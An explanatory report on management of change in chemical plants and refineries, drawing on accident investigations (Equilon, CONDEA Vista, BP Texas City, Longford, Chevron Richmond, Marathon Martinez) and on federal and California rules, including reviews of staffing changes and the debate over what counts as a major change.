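The federal clause has no exception for emergencies, so a firm must address the clause's five matters before making even an urgent change. A short discussion may be enough if the firm's written procedure provides for one. Under the gases association's guide, at least two technically competent people, one designated by senior line management, assess the change and approve it verbally. They tell everyone affected and make some record, such as a text message, a recorded call or an entry in the shift book.

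The guide calls for validating the change "as soon as possible" afterwards. A fixed number of days and a named person responsible would be better, because other work can delay the review once the danger has passed. Three days would allow for most weekends. The reviewers also need the power to reverse the change, or they will only be justifying a decision others have already made.

The definition of an emergency can be very wide. Mosaic includes situations that need fast action to avoid "severe economic impact", and the gases association includes the risk of failing to supply customers. Nypro could probably have used either definition to justify the bypass at Flixborough. The association's definition has some merit, since some of its members supply medical gases and an interruption could endanger patients. For most plants, though, it seems right to treat a change as an emergency only if it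 would be dangerous to leave the equipment shut down until the specialists arrive. Managers can also count the emergencies each unit declares and check whether they cluster around production deadlines.

### Equilon Anacortes

*Management of Change* (2001), a CSB safety bulletin, describes two accidents in autumn 1998 in which staff faced an unfamiliar problem and had time to study it.

The first was at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in a delayed coker. This unit heats tar-like oil to make lighter fuels and leaves behind coke, a solid resembling coal. The hot oil fills a drum several storeys high. Operators inject steam to open passages through the tarry mass, then inject water, which flows through the passages and cools it. They then open the top and bottom of the drum and cut out the coke.

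On 24 November a storm cut the power when one drum was about 7% full. Power returned after two hours and steam ten hours later, but by then the oil in the pipe leading to the drum had begun to solidify. The operators could not get steam into the drum by the normal route, so they could not cool it as usual.

The refinery had faced a partly filled drum before, in 1996. Staff added water, and when they opened the drum, a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke poured out. Internal investigators recommended a written procedure for such drums, but nobody completed it. The process supervisor in 1998 knew about the earlier incident and told the night shift not to add water and to let the drum stand.

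The next morning the supervisor and the operators met to decide how to empty the drum, with no engineer present. The exposed part of the bottom flange felt cool. Sensors on the drum's outer surface read about 230°F (110°C), compared with 800°F (427°C) for a typical full drum. One operator suggested adding 100 barrels of water, but the supervisor was worried about a repeat of 1996. They concluded that the contents had cooled and that they could open the drum if they first blew in some steam through a hose, though probably very little steam got through.

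As precautions, they kept the number of people to a minimum and had the workers who removed the bolts wear breathing apparatus, in case toxic compounds remained in the tar. But they expected the tar to drain slowly. When an operator lowered the bottom cover, hot vapour rushed out and burst into flames, killing the supervisor, an operator and four contractors.

Only the outer layer had cooled. In the core, the remaining heat was still breaking down the oil and creating a pocket of hot, volatile oil under pressure. A rough calculation explains the misleading readings. In a time t, cooling penetrates a still mass to a depth of about √(αt), where α is the thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly heat spreads through a material. For heavy oil α is roughly 10⁻⁷ m²/s. The fire came about 37 hours after the power failure, or 133,000 seconds, which gives:

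√(10⁻⁷ × 133,000) = 0.12 m

Twelve centimetres of cooler tar is enough to cool the wall and its sensors while leaving the middle of the drum almost as hot as before. The CSB says that heat transfer calculations would have shown the drum needed weeks to cool. An engineer at the morning meeting could have worked this out in a few minutes if someone had asked.

### CONDEA Vista

Specialists did take part at the CONDEA Vista plant in Baltimore, which made a raw material for detergents. About three months before the accident, the plant stopped adding its catalyst, aluminium chloride, as a powder and instead added powdered aluminium, which turned into the catalyst inside the reactor. The metal was denser, and staff at first added too much of it. The stirrer could not keep it suspended, so it settled as sludge and blocked the bottom outlet.

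Staff tried to clear the blockage with high-pressure nitrogen and then with a flow of oil, but neither worked. A plant chemist tested a sample of the sludge and found that it reacted with water, giving off heat and hydrochloric acid gas. He still thought water was a suitable solvent, and he and an engineer recommended an 8:1 ratio of water to solids, added as fast as possible so that the surplus water would absorb the heat. This could work only if nothing interrupted the flow. The laboratory test was also a poor guide because the reactor held far more material and gas could not escape from it as freely.

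After the water went in, the temperature reading rose by 5 to 10°C and levelled off, and the chemist and the engineer went home. The sensor was in a stagnant pipe between the reactor and another vessel, so it did not show the true temperature. The shift supervisor then phoned the process supervisor, who had not been in that day, and they agreed to try a short burst of steam at the blocked outlet. The night shift received a one-line written instruction, which the night supervisor understood to mean continuous steam. Within minutes the steam reacted with the aluminium and the catalyst residue, and the reactor exploded. Four people were injured, and the damage cost about $13 million.

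Having experts on hand was not enough. Nobody did a hazard analysis of the plan to add water, and the supervisors added the use of steam to the plan without consulting the chemist or the engineer again.

The CSB advised firms to apply MOC to abnormal situations, changes to procedures and departures from standard operating conditions, as well as to new equipment. It cited a 1989 industry guide that called this a variance procedure. Under this procedure, the proposer writes much the same proposal as for any other change, including how long the departure will last, and a manager accepts or rejects it. Recording the duration might by itself have prevented the explosion at CONDEA Vista.

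Operators correct small deviations all day, and no plant could review every one. The CSB relies on well-defined limits to identify those that need review. Such limits would have been little help at Equilon, where the temperature reading was falsely reassuring. A more useful trigger for review there would have been the lack of a written procedure for what the staff were about to do. The same trigger would have flagged the use of steam at CONDEA Vista.

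### The trailers at BP Texas City

BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas, already had a rule much like the one the CSB recommended. Its MOC policy covered changes to start-up procedures, any decision to run a system outside its safe operating limits, and the placement of occupied buildings, including temporary ones. On 23 March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. The following account relies on the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

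The release had separate causes. Operators were restarting part of the isomerization unit, which makes components for petrol, and for three hours they fed liquid into a tall distillation tower without letting any out. At 1.04 pm the liquid was 158 feet deep, but a wrongly calibrated instrument showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm had failed. The CSB also blamed tired operators, poor supervision and too few staff. Liquid overflowed through the tower's relief valves into a blowdown drum, which collects discharged liquid and vapour, and then out of the top of an open stack. There was no flare to burn the vapour, and an idling vehicle probably ignited it.

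The temporary trailers played no part in any of this, but they largely determined how many people died. All 15 people killed were contractors in or near the trailers, and none was involved in the start-up. They were there for maintenance work on another unit across the road, and the trailers stood beside the isomerization unit because the open ground there was convenient.

BP staff opened an MOC for the first of these trailers, a wooden double-wide office, in September 2004. The trailer stood about 120 feet (37 m) from the blowdown drum. The review team brainstormed what-if questions and then filled in a checklist, which asked whether the trailer would be within 350 feet (107 m) of a process unit. They correctly answered yes, which meant they had to analyse the location using a company workbook. Nobody on the team had learned how to use the workbook, and instead of doing the analysis they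 attached a drawing of the trailer's interior layout and measured the trailer's distance from a nearby warehouse.

BP's procedure did not allow a change to begin until staff had resolved all the action items from the review. Contractors moved into the trailer in November anyway. On the day of the explosion, two items were still open, and the unit's superintendent had never approved the change. In January and February 2005, BP placed nine more trailers in the area without an MOC. The workbook required users to treat a cluster of trailers as one building, so BP should have reassessed the whole group each time a trailer arrived.

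The double-wide trailer normally held 13 people, but a weekly meeting on 23 March raised the number to 20 or 22 (the CSB gives both figures). Twelve people died there and three in a smaller trailer. Even without moving the trailers, BP could have saved them by following its own start-up policy, which required managers to confirm that non-essential people had left the unit and neighbouring units, but nobody carried out that check.

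It is less certain that a correct siting analysis would have saved them. The workbook excluded a building from further study if its occupants spent less than 200 person-hours a week there in total, averaged over a year. Take a trailer in which 20 people work 40 hours a week for eight weeks:

20 × 40 × 8/52 = 123 person-hours a week

The trailer passes when its occupancy is averaged over the year, although its occupancy while in use is four times the limit. According to the CSB, this averaging excluded nearly all the refinery's trailers. The double-wide might not have passed, since 13 people working 40 hours a week for half the year average 260 person-hours a week. But the next stage relied on optimistic estimates of blast damage. The workbook's estimate was that 10% of the occupants of a wooden building would die at about the pressure that hit the nearest trailers, but more than half of those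 in the double-wide died. A well-trained team could therefore have followed the workbook exactly and left the trailer where it was.

In September 2004 an email from BP's Whiting refinery pointed out the workbook's weaknesses, including the averaging. Texas City dismissed the concern because the checklist specified 350 feet, and the risk of death at that distance was very low. But the checklist allowed trailers closer than that as long as they were analyzed. Trailers had also become a regular part of the refinery. In 2002 it had installed utility connections for them on that same ground and left the connections in place, and by 2004 it had 122 trailers with about 800 occupants. BP found after the explosion that most of the trailers had never been through an MOC review.

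Poor change review also contributed to the release, though less directly. In 15 of the last 19 start-ups, including the one on 23 March, operators had filled the tower above the range of its level instrument because a low level could damage the furnace. Managers also let them mark any step of the procedure "not applicable" and do something else. BP's policy called for an MOC in such cases, but by then nobody regarded these practices as departures from normal.

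The blowdown drum had deteriorated in a similar way. In 2003 BP put it back into service with collapsed internal trays, and its cooling water had been off for years. BP did not do an MOC for either change. Fixing both problems would probably not have prevented the overflow, because about 52,000 gallons left the tower in six minutes and the drum and stack held less than 19,000. But an MOC review might have led BP to reconsider replacing the drum with a flare.

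In 2001, BP's own auditors found changes made without MOCs and recommended refresher training. In 2004, they found that staff were still making changes before anyone had signed them off.

After the explosion, BP banned occupied trailers from areas at risk of a blast, even if that meant putting them outside the refinery. The CSB's *Urgent Recommendation* led the American Petroleum Institute to write separate guidance on portable buildings. Some refineries had acted earlier. Husky's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, which had an explosion in 2018, had moved its contractor trailers off the site in the early 2000s, according to a 2025 CSB digest. From 2013, it also required blast-resistant trailers for contractors during maintenance shutdowns.

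## Reviewing changes to staffing and organization

Changes to staffing and organization can make a plant more dangerous even when the equipment stays the same. Management of organizational change applies MOC to staffing, shifts, responsibilities and reporting lines. On 21 September 1992, fires at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, England, killed five employees during the cleaning of a vessel that held potentially unstable sludge. According to HSE's 2003 guidance, *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, the job had been organized after a recent reorganization by inexperienced team leaders who reported to an overworked area manager.

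Cutting the number of operators often means longer hours for those who remain. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week. Five people on 40-hour contracts provide 200 hours, or 170 after a 15% allowance for holidays, sickness and training. Four people provide only 136, so the firm has to cover the other 32 hours, nearly three 12-hour shifts a week, with overtime. The roster looks much the same as before because the post is always filled, but the operator is more likely to be tired.

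Merging two posts can fail even if the combined work fits into a shift, because both jobs may need attention at the same moment. A specialist who leaves takes unwritten knowledge with them, such as how a particular pump sounds before it fails. A firm that contracts out its maintenance can lose the ability to tell whether the contractor is doing the work properly. HSE advises such a firm to remain an "intelligent customer", with enough technical competence to judge the work and a plan in case the contractor can't deliver.

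### Why a procedure for equipment fits poorly

The replacement-in-kind test, which compares a new part such as a valve with its design specification, doesn't work well for people because an organization has no such specification. A new engineer may have the same title and degree as the previous one but know far less about the plant. Job descriptions list duties and qualifications, but rarely how much combined experience a night shift needs.

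A reorganization is also hard to test in advance. A firm can pressure-test a pipe before start-up, but the effects of losing maintenance staff may take six months or a year to appear. HSE found that firms often analysed organizational changes less thoroughly than plant changes, because they understood the effects less well and had no robust, generally accepted method.

Rank can make a reorganization harder to review than an equipment change. A supervisor who wants a different valve needs a manager's approval, but a reorganization often comes from an executive or a parent company, so the reviewers work for the people who proposed it. HSE recommends independent reviewers from inside or outside the firm. Outsiders seem much better for a change that comes from the top, since an internal reviewer can be independent of the project but not of the chief executive. Employees may have reason to exaggerate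 the danger if their jobs are at stake, but HSE warns managers not to miss serious issues among the complaints.

When HSE wrote its guidance, British nuclear licences required operators to submit their most significant organizational changes to HSE, the nuclear regulator, for agreement before making them.

### What the federal rule covers

The federal MOC clause does not mention staffing. In *Management of Organizational Change*, Fairfax (2009), then OSHA's director of enforcement programs, explained to the agency's regional administrators how the clause applies to reorganizations.

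An organizational change requires an MOC review if it leads, or could reasonably be expected to lead, to a change in chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. If a firm cuts the number of operators, those who remain may be unable to follow the existing procedures. The firm then has to carry out a review and make sure that the smaller crew can run the process safely, in emergencies as well as in normal production. A cut in the maintenance budget also requires a review if it makes the firm alter its procedures for testing or repairing equipment. Changes to corporate or administrative staff whose duties are unrelated to operations or maintenance do not require one.

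Fairfax told inspectors to consider a citation if a firm made a covered change without a written MOC procedure, or if it reviewed a change in response to a known hazard but didn't take the necessary safety actions in time.

The memorandum interprets the clause but cannot extend it, which leaves some gaps. Suppose a firm replaces four veteran operators with four newcomers. The memorandum lists staff experience among the possible triggers, but the written procedures can stay the same, so the firm could argue that nothing the clause covers has changed. It could make the same argument about longer shifts, which the memorandum does not mention, or about moving an engineer to head office. The firm also has to predict how a reorganization will affect the process before it knows whether it must study that effect.

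Some changes happen without anyone proposing them. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* gives the example of an ageing workforce in an organization that otherwise seems static. A firm could catch this by reviewing the experience of each unit's staff every year.

### Mapping, testing, phasing and monitoring

HSE's guidance starts with preparation, in which the firm writes a procedure, makes senior managers accountable, and involves the people whose jobs will change, including contractors. The firm should consider every organizational change, because changes that seem unrelated to safety may affect it indirectly. The effort should be proportionate to the hazard.

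The firm then maps tasks to people. It lists everyone affected and records what each person does, the skills and time each task requires, and any role the person has in an emergency. It does the same for the new organization and compares the two maps. The table shows part of a map for an invented plant where the only process engineer would move to head office.

| Task | Before | After | What the map reveals |
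|---|---|---|---|
| Approve new alarm settings | Engineer, on site | Same engineer, by email | Slower, but workable |
| Explain unusual readings to operators | Engineer, in person | Same engineer, by phone | Operators must first recognise that a reading is unusual |
| Walk round the unit each morning | Engineer, by habit | Nobody | The walk was in no job description |
| Give technical advice in an emergency | Engineer, on site | Shift supervisor | The supervisor is already directing the response |

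Reviewers who rely only on documents could easily miss the morning walk, so HSE recommends discussing the work with the people who do it.

A map shows who will do each task, but not whether they can do everything at once in a crisis, so HSE recommends testing the new arrangements against foreseeable upsets and emergencies. Suppose managers want to cut a unit's crew from four people to three. Routine work takes 30 person-hours in each 12-hour shift. Three people have 36 person-hours available, so they would be busy 83% of the time and would appear to cope.

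Now suppose that flammable liquid starts to leak. For the first ten minutes, one person has to stay at the control panel and another has to wait at the gate to direct the fire brigade. Someone must also close a valve by hand (five minutes), start the fire pump (five) and find a missing contractor (eight):

10 + 10 + 5 + 5 + 8 = 38 person-minutes

Four operators have 40 person-minutes, which is just enough for the work, but three have only 30. The firm could keep the fourth operator or install a remote-controlled valve and an automatic fire pump, which would reduce the work to 28 person-minutes. The new equipment would need a separate MOC review, and the smaller crew would have almost no spare time to cover for an injured operator.

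A reorganization meant to reduce the workload usually increases it during the transition, because people have to learn new jobs, write procedures and cover for colleagues in training. HSE advises making the change in phases where possible, and not reducing staff until the required safety actions are complete. The firm should decide beforehand what would show that each phase is ready. For a smaller crew, the evidence could be a successful emergency drill by every shift.

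Finally, the firm monitors measures such as overtime and the maintenance backlog, and it should start before the change to establish a baseline. HSE also wants firms to review the change six months to a year afterwards and to be willing to reverse it. Reversing a layoff is much harder than refitting an old valve, because the operators may have found other jobs, so firms have a strong reason to make cuts gradually.

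HSE wants the senior manager who championed the change to lead these later reviews, and says independent reviewers may take part. It would be better to require independent reviewers, since that manager has an interest in finding that the change worked.

### The Longford explosion

Esso ran a gas processing plant at Longford, about 200 km east of Melbourne, Australia. In 1992 it moved all the plant's engineers to Melbourne and expected them to monitor the plant from there. The move was meant to let them serve more facilities "more efficiently", according to *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), a summary of a book about an accident at the plant by Andrew Hopkins of the Australian National University.

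Esso also changed the roles of operators and maintenance staff between 1993 and 1997. The operators worked 12-hour shifts in five teams, each with one supervisor (Clarke, 2000, *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*).

On 25 September 1998, a pump shutdown stopped the flow of warm oil through part of the plant, and a heat exchanger that the oil normally heated became extremely cold. Steel can become brittle at low temperatures, and sudden warming then stresses it. When staff restarted the flow of warm oil, the exchanger fractured and released flammable vapour and liquid, which ignited.

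The explosion killed two Esso employees and seriously injured eight, and the last fires burned until the evening of 27 September. Victoria depended heavily on Longford for its gas. AIDR, an Australian disaster research body, estimates in *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* that the accident affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about A$1.3 billion.

The state government appointed a Royal Commission under Daryl Dawson, which published its report, *The Esso Longford gas plant accident*, in 1999. The Commission found that moving the engineers was a permanent change to operating practices, and that Esso's MOC policy called for a risk assessment first. WSWS (1999), a socialist news site that quotes this finding, says Esso did not do one.

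It is less clear how far the move contributed to the explosion. Hopkins considered it crucial, because it left the operators without the engineering support they were used to. But the Commission concluded that the ultimate cause was Esso's failure to give employees the knowledge they needed to deal with the events of that day.

There is good reason to doubt that keeping the engineers at Longford would have prevented the accident. The plant ran for six years after they left, and operators could still ask the engineers in Melbourne for help. An engineer on site would have made a difference only by recognising the danger and intervening before the restart. Exxon, Esso's parent company, had already drawn attention to cold embrittlement after earlier incidents, so Esso could have taught the operators about it wherever its engineers worked.

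The answer also depends on the purpose of the causal explanation. Hopkins (2003), in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, observed that the parties at the Commission selected causes based on self-interest, accident prevention or legal liability. A lawyer trying to establish liability may have little use for an office move six years earlier, but someone trying to prevent the next accident might start there because managers can control such decisions.

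The Commission's explanation and Hopkins's are compatible. Operators learn partly by talking to engineers, so the engineers' move may have contributed to the lack of knowledge that the Commission blamed. A task map in 1992 could have shown that nobody was taking over this informal teaching. It might not have prevented the explosion, because someone would also have had to realise that the operators needed to know about brittle steel.

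### Replacement workers at Martinez

Marathon Petroleum has made two major changes to staffing at its plant in Martinez, California, since 2020. It first laid off 700 people when it stopped refining crude oil there. When it reopened the plant in 2023 to make fuel from vegetable oil and animal fat, it had about 220 workers there, according to Inside Climate News' *California Biofuel Refinery Workers Say Understaffing and Fatigue Threaten Their Safety*.

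In November 2023, a furnace tube overheated and burst during the first start-up of a converted unit at Marathon's Martinez refinery, and the fire critically burned an operator. A union official says that the vast majority of those starting the unit had worked there for less than six months. The union, which is in dispute with Marathon, is worried about staffing, and a review that the county commissioned after the fire also identified understaffing as a key issue, according to KQED's *Martinez Renewable Refinery Workers Strike Amid Contract Dispute, Demand Safer Conditions*. KQED's *Marathon's Martinez Refinery Hit With State Fines Over Fire That Burned Worker* reports that Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, imposed $188,000 in penalties for alleged violations of nine regulations.

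The second change began on 27 April 2026, when the plant's union members went on strike. A Marathon spokesperson told Local News Matters that "trained and qualified Marathon employees" had taken over their work. In June the union offered to return unconditionally, but Marathon refused, which turned the strike into a lockout. In July the company said the people running the plant included supervisors, engineers and technical experts with extensive experience and training.

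Cal/OSHA has since fined Marathon over the training of these replacements, as Gross (2026) reported in *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations* on 19 November. The state said that Marathon had not properly trained all of them and had exposed them to potentially deadly hazards. Employers can appeal Cal/OSHA citations, so the outcome may change.

General experience is a poor substitute for training on a particular unit. An engineer may understand the chemistry and still not know which valve to close when a furnace overheats. With a task map, Marathon would have had to name a replacement for each of the absent workers' tasks and check that this person was trained to do it.

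According to *Evaluation of Petition No. 601 to Amend Title 8 Section 5189.1* (Wilson, Hoffman and colleagues, 2024), Martinez comes under California's older process safety rule, which is very similar to the federal one. The older rule has separate training requirements, so an inspector can act on poor training without first deciding whether a new workforce counts as a change. California's newer refinery rule explicitly requires reviews of lasting organizational changes, but it covers only plants that process petroleum. In July 2026 Cal/OSHA was still working on an amendment to extend it to renewable fuel plants like Martinez.

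## Extra analysis for major changes: California's refinery rule

California's refinery rule, section 5189.1 of the state's workplace regulations, requires much more of a refinery planning a major change than the federal rule does. Teams must first study how the changed equipment could corrode or break, and must look for ways to eliminate hazards before relying on alarms and procedures. The state adopted the rule in 2017, five years after a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond.

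### The Chevron Richmond fire

The CSB's final report, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), is the main source for this account. On the afternoon of 6 August 2012, an operator noticed oil dripping from a pipe in the crude unit, where the refinery first distils its crude. The pipe carried hot light gas oil, which is similar to diesel. Staff and the refinery's own firefighters tried to find the leak and decide what to do. The unit kept running while they removed insulation from the pipe. At about 6.30 pm the pipe burst.

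A cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 employees. Eighteen got out before it ignited about two minutes later, and the other, a firefighter inside a fire engine, escaped through the flames in protective clothing. Six employees had minor injuries. The smoke did more harm outside the refinery, where about 15,000 people sought medical treatment over the following weeks, mostly for breathing problems, chest pain, sore throats and headaches.

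The pipe failed because of sulfidation corrosion, in which sulfur compounds in hot oil react with the iron in steel and thin the wall. The rate depends on the temperature, the amount of sulfur and the type of steel. Carbon steel with very little silicon, like the section that burst, can corrode several times faster than steel with slightly more. Two lengths of pipe that look the same and meet the same specification could therefore wear out decades apart. Chevron's inspectors took most of their measurements at elbows and other fittings, so they missed the straight section that was thinning fastest. By 2012, that section had lost about 90% of its wall thickness near the break.

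In the ten years before the fire, Chevron's corrosion specialists made at least six recommendations to inspect the pipe more thoroughly or replace it with a better steel, but managers did not effectively carry them out. In 2009 Chevron's technical company advised the company's refineries to measure every section of carbon steel pipe at risk from sulfidation. The Richmond refinery did not do this for the pipe that burst.

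The fire was therefore mainly a failure of inspection and follow-up, with change review playing a smaller part. The sulfur content of the crude oil had risen considerably over the years, which the CSB thought had probably sped up the corrosion. But the sulfur stayed below the limit in the unit's design basis, so a screener who checked only that limit would have seen no change to review.

A change inside the limits can still matter, because inspectors schedule their work around an expected rate of corrosion. A pipe with 3 mm of steel to spare that loses 0.2 mm a year will last 15 years, so an inspection in year 12 will find the thinning in time. If a new feed raises the loss to 0.3 mm a year, the pipe lasts only 10 years and bursts before the inspection. A review of the new feed could have moved the inspection to an earlier date. At Richmond, though, the specialists' warnings already justified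 replacing the pipe, and it is hard to be confident that managers would have acted on one more recommendation.

### Why California did not adopt a safety case

In response to the fire, CSB staff proposed that California regulate its refineries through safety cases. In a safety case, an operator sets out its major hazards and how it controls them, and a regulator examines the document. The refining industry opposed the idea. Catherine Reheis-Boyd, president of the Western States Petroleum Association, a trade group, said it could "inject a high level of complexity and confusion" into existing safety programmes, according to BIC Magazine's *CSB throws out safety case regime for CA refineries*.

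In January 2014 a divided board declined to accept the staff's report, as Rogers reported in *Richmond* (2014). Board member Beth Rosenberg said the goal was to make the report stronger. The CSB later asked California to strengthen its process safety regulations and add some features of the safety case approach to them.

A working group set up by California's governor called for a task force to revise the refinery rules, strengthen enforcement and improve emergency preparedness. Cal/OSHA then drafted section 5189.1, and the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, the only state body that can adopt such standards, approved it in 2017. Like the federal standard, the rule lets firms approve their own changes, but it prescribes far more of what they must do first. It applied to 11 refineries, according to the Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025).

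### What makes a change major

California's current rule, the Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, starts with a procedure for all changes that is close to the federal one. It exempts replacements in kind and lists much the same five matters to address, but it fills some gaps in the federal rule. The refinery has to document how it addressed them and use qualified people and methods that suit the hazard and complexity of the change. The procedure also has to cover temporary pipe repairs.

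A change is major if it does any one of these things:

- It introduces a new process, new process equipment or a new highly hazardous material.
- It takes operation outside established safe operating limits.
- It introduces a new process safety hazard or makes an existing one worse.

The last of these is the broadest because it depends on the effect of the change, not its type. It is also the hardest to apply, since someone has to judge before the full analysis begins whether a hazard has become worse.

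If the process has a known damage mechanism (a way that equipment deteriorates or breaks), the refinery must re-examine its damage mechanism review before it approves a major change. If the change might introduce a new mechanism, the refinery needs a new review. The team must include people who know about inspection, materials failure and the operation of the unit. They check whether the materials suit the service, which operating conditions could speed up the damage, and what the inspection history and experience elsewhere in the industry show. At Richmond, such a team would have had to consider rising sulfur and low-silicon steel together.

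Before making the change, the refinery must also complete a hierarchy of hazard controls analysis. The team has to recommend measures in a fixed order of preference, starting with those that eliminate a hazard. The table applies this order to the earlier example of a block valve between a vessel and its relief valve.

| Order of preference | What it does | Possible measure for the vessel |
|---|---|---|
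| First-order inherent safety | Eliminates the hazard | Replace the flammable liquid with one that does not burn |
| Second-order inherent safety | Makes the hazard less severe or a release less likely, without add-on devices | Leave out the block valve |
| Passive safeguard | Works through the design, with no moving parts | Build the vessel to withstand the highest pressure it could reach |
| Active safeguard | Detects a problem and responds | Add a second relief valve |
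| Procedural safeguard | Relies on people following instructions | Lock the block valve open and check the lock |

The fixed order is useful because the cheapest measure is often at the bottom. Williams Geismar relied on car seals for its reboilers, and staff misunderstood where the seals belonged. A team following the California rule could still recommend a seal, but only for the risk that remained after the team had considered every measure higher in the order.

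### When a refinery can reject a recommendation

The federal change clause lets a manager reject a reviewer's recommendation. In California, a refinery can reject a recommendation from either of the two extra analyses only if it can demonstrate in writing that the analysis contains material factual errors, that the recommendation is irrelevant to process safety, or that it is infeasible. Cost can be a factor in judging feasibility, but not the only one. The refinery can also substitute another measure if it is at least as protective.

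The team members can then comment on the rejection, and the refinery must record their comments and its final decision. This would have made it harder for recommendations like those at Richmond to go unanswered. A manager there would have had to either accept the better steel and set a completion date or document a defensible reason for refusing it.

The rule has two weak points. First, its limits on rejecting recommendations do not cover those from an ordinary MOC review, so whether the limits apply depends on whether the refinery classifies the change as major. Second, the team's recommendations must be in the MOC file before a major change goes ahead, but the rule does not clearly require the refinery to have carried them out by then. It does require this for a wholly new process, but other corrective actions can take up to 30 months, or until the next planned shutdown if the work needs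 one. The refinery must use interim safeguards if a hazard needs attention sooner.

The rule does not require the state to approve a change, however large. Cal/OSHA can demand any document the rule requires the refinery to produce, so an inspector can question a rejected recommendation, but usually after the change has been made. The refinery manager is responsible for complying with the rule.

### Workers in the reviews

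Federal law requires a firm to consult employees when it designs its MOC procedure. California's refinery rule gives operating and maintenance workers and their representatives a right to "effective participation" in every phase of the change reviews. The union can choose who takes part. Workers and their representatives can see everything the refinery collects under the rule, including trade secrets, though the refinery can make them sign a confidentiality agreement.

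Once the plant is running, the rule also lets any worker, including a contractor, refuse a task that could reasonably lead to death or serious harm, and recommend a shutdown. The qualified operator in charge of a unit can order one. At Richmond, the crude unit kept operating for more than two hours after the operator found the leak, so this authority could matter a great deal in a similar case if operators feel able to use it.

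A refinery can formally include employees in change reviews but give them little real chance to participate. In comments reproduced in CalEPA's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), Contra Costa Health, the county agency that oversees accident prevention at the refineries around Richmond and Martinez, said its inspectors had seen invitations sent as little as five minutes before a meeting. It also said some refineries had waited to hold a change review until the employees who opposed the change were off shift.

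### Changes to staffing

Section 5189.1 does not leave a refinery to work out whether a reorganization might affect its equipment or procedures, as the federal rule does. It lists the organizational changes that need a written assessment by a team:

- reducing staffing levels;
- reducing employees' classification levels;
- changing the length of shifts;
- increasing employees' responsibilities by 15% or more.

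The duty applies if the change will last more than 90 days and affects operations, engineering, maintenance, health and safety, or emergency response. The assessment must consider factors such as fatigue, workload and experience. The refinery manager, or someone the manager designates, must then certify after reasonable inquiry that the assessment is accurate and that the change meets the rule's requirements.

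These triggers are much easier to enforce than a general duty to consider staffing. However, the rule gives no method for measuring a 15% increase in responsibility, so people could disagree about whether a change reaches that threshold. The triggers also might not cover a change like Esso's at Longford. Moving engineers to another city does not reduce their number or alter anyone's shift, so an assessment would be required only if someone recognised how much extra work the operators had taken on.

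### The dispute over "major change"

In July 2019 the Western States Petroleum Association sued the state twice. It argued in state court that parts of the rule were unclear, unnecessary and inconsistent with the underlying statutes. It argued in federal court that the provisions on employee representatives conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, which governs bargaining between employers and unions.

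The association and three state bodies signed a *Settlement Agreement* in September 2024. Cal/OSHA promised to propose and support an agreed set of amendments, and the California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA) promised to propose matching amendments to its own rule on accidental releases from refineries. The Standards Board had to hold a vote but could vote no. The United Steelworkers, the refinery workers' union, had joined the lawsuits on the state's side but refused to sign.

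In November 2025 the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text* (2025) set out the new definition of a major change. Introducing a new process would still always be major. New equipment, a new hazardous material or an alteration to an existing process would be major only if it led to operation outside established safe limits. A new or worsened hazard would no longer make a change major on its own.

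The industry complained that the old trigger was unclear. The association told CalEPA that a refinery and an inspector might disagree in good faith about whether a change worsened a hazard, whereas both can check a temperature against a limit. It added that other changes would still go through an ordinary MOC review, which would leave more resources for the changes with a real effect on safety.

The rule's definition of process equipment includes instruments, so read literally, it could require both extra analyses for a new pressure gauge. If engineers spend their time on small changes like that, they have less time to analyze major ones, such as a new reactor.

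In its published reasons for the proposal, the Standards Board went further and described the whole package as a clarification. It estimated that updating procedures and training materials would cost the 11 refineries about $21,000 in total, and it listed no savings from doing fewer analyses. The board also worried that if it did nothing, the association might sue again and get the protections overturned, and that any refinery cited by Cal/OSHA could raise the same objections in its defence.

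The proposed definition seems to have done more than clarify the existing one. Under the existing rule, all new process equipment counts as a major change unless it is a replacement in kind. The proposal would have exempted new equipment that stayed within the safe limits.

The critics included the CSB, which pointed out in its comments that CalEPA had given no examples of the old definition being too broad. The CSB thought guidance and training could deal with inconsistent decisions. It warned that the new wording could leave hazards "to go unanalyzed until a catastrophic incident occurs". Robert Travis of the United Steelworkers similarly argued that some new equipment is far more dangerous than what it replaces but runs within the same limits.

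Contra Costa Health, which had the most detailed objection, argued that limits set for the old design are little help in judging whether new equipment is sound, and that the best time to look for a safer design is before installation. CalEPA replied that refineries would still have to do the hazard controls analysis for new equipment that "could impact safe operation". But that test is broader than the one in the text, which covers only operation outside the limits.

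The county also described a way to make the old trigger less subjective. Its auditors compare each change with the scenarios in the refinery's process hazard analysis and treat it as major if it adds a scenario or raises a risk ranking. People can still disagree about a ranking, but they have a written starting point. Kern County's health department suggested a similar approach, in which the refinery would document a risk ranking to show whether a change needed the full analysis.

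Some of the county's other objections were weaker. It feared that a refinery might avoid documenting its safe limits so that no change could fall outside them. CalEPA answered that refineries already have to record limits for temperature, pressure and other variables. The county also thought the new test might cover too many changes, such as a clamp on a leaking pipe or an interlock bypassed for less than 72 hours, if either took the process outside its limits. Such changes would often be major under the existing rule too.

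The critics disagreed on some points. The BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, opposed the package as a whole, but the alliance's Charlotte Brody told CalEPA that most of the new wording on major changes could be "clarifying rather than weakening" if the state left the definition of a highly hazardous material unchanged. The proposal would have excluded small quantities from that definition.

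Worker participation was just as contentious. The proposal would have let a refinery satisfy the duty by giving advance notice of a review and considering what the participants said. It set no minimum notice, although Contra Costa Health asked for 72 hours except in emergencies. The association worried that employees could otherwise delay reviews. The proposal would also have required representatives to be qualified on-site employees, which would have excluded experts from the national union. People on site are more likely to know how the work is really done, but outsiders may know what went wrong at another refinery, and a review of the pipe at Richmond would have needed both kinds of knowledge.

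One part of the package would have made the rule stricter by requiring the hazard controls team to give a reason in its report for each safer measure it considered but did not recommend.

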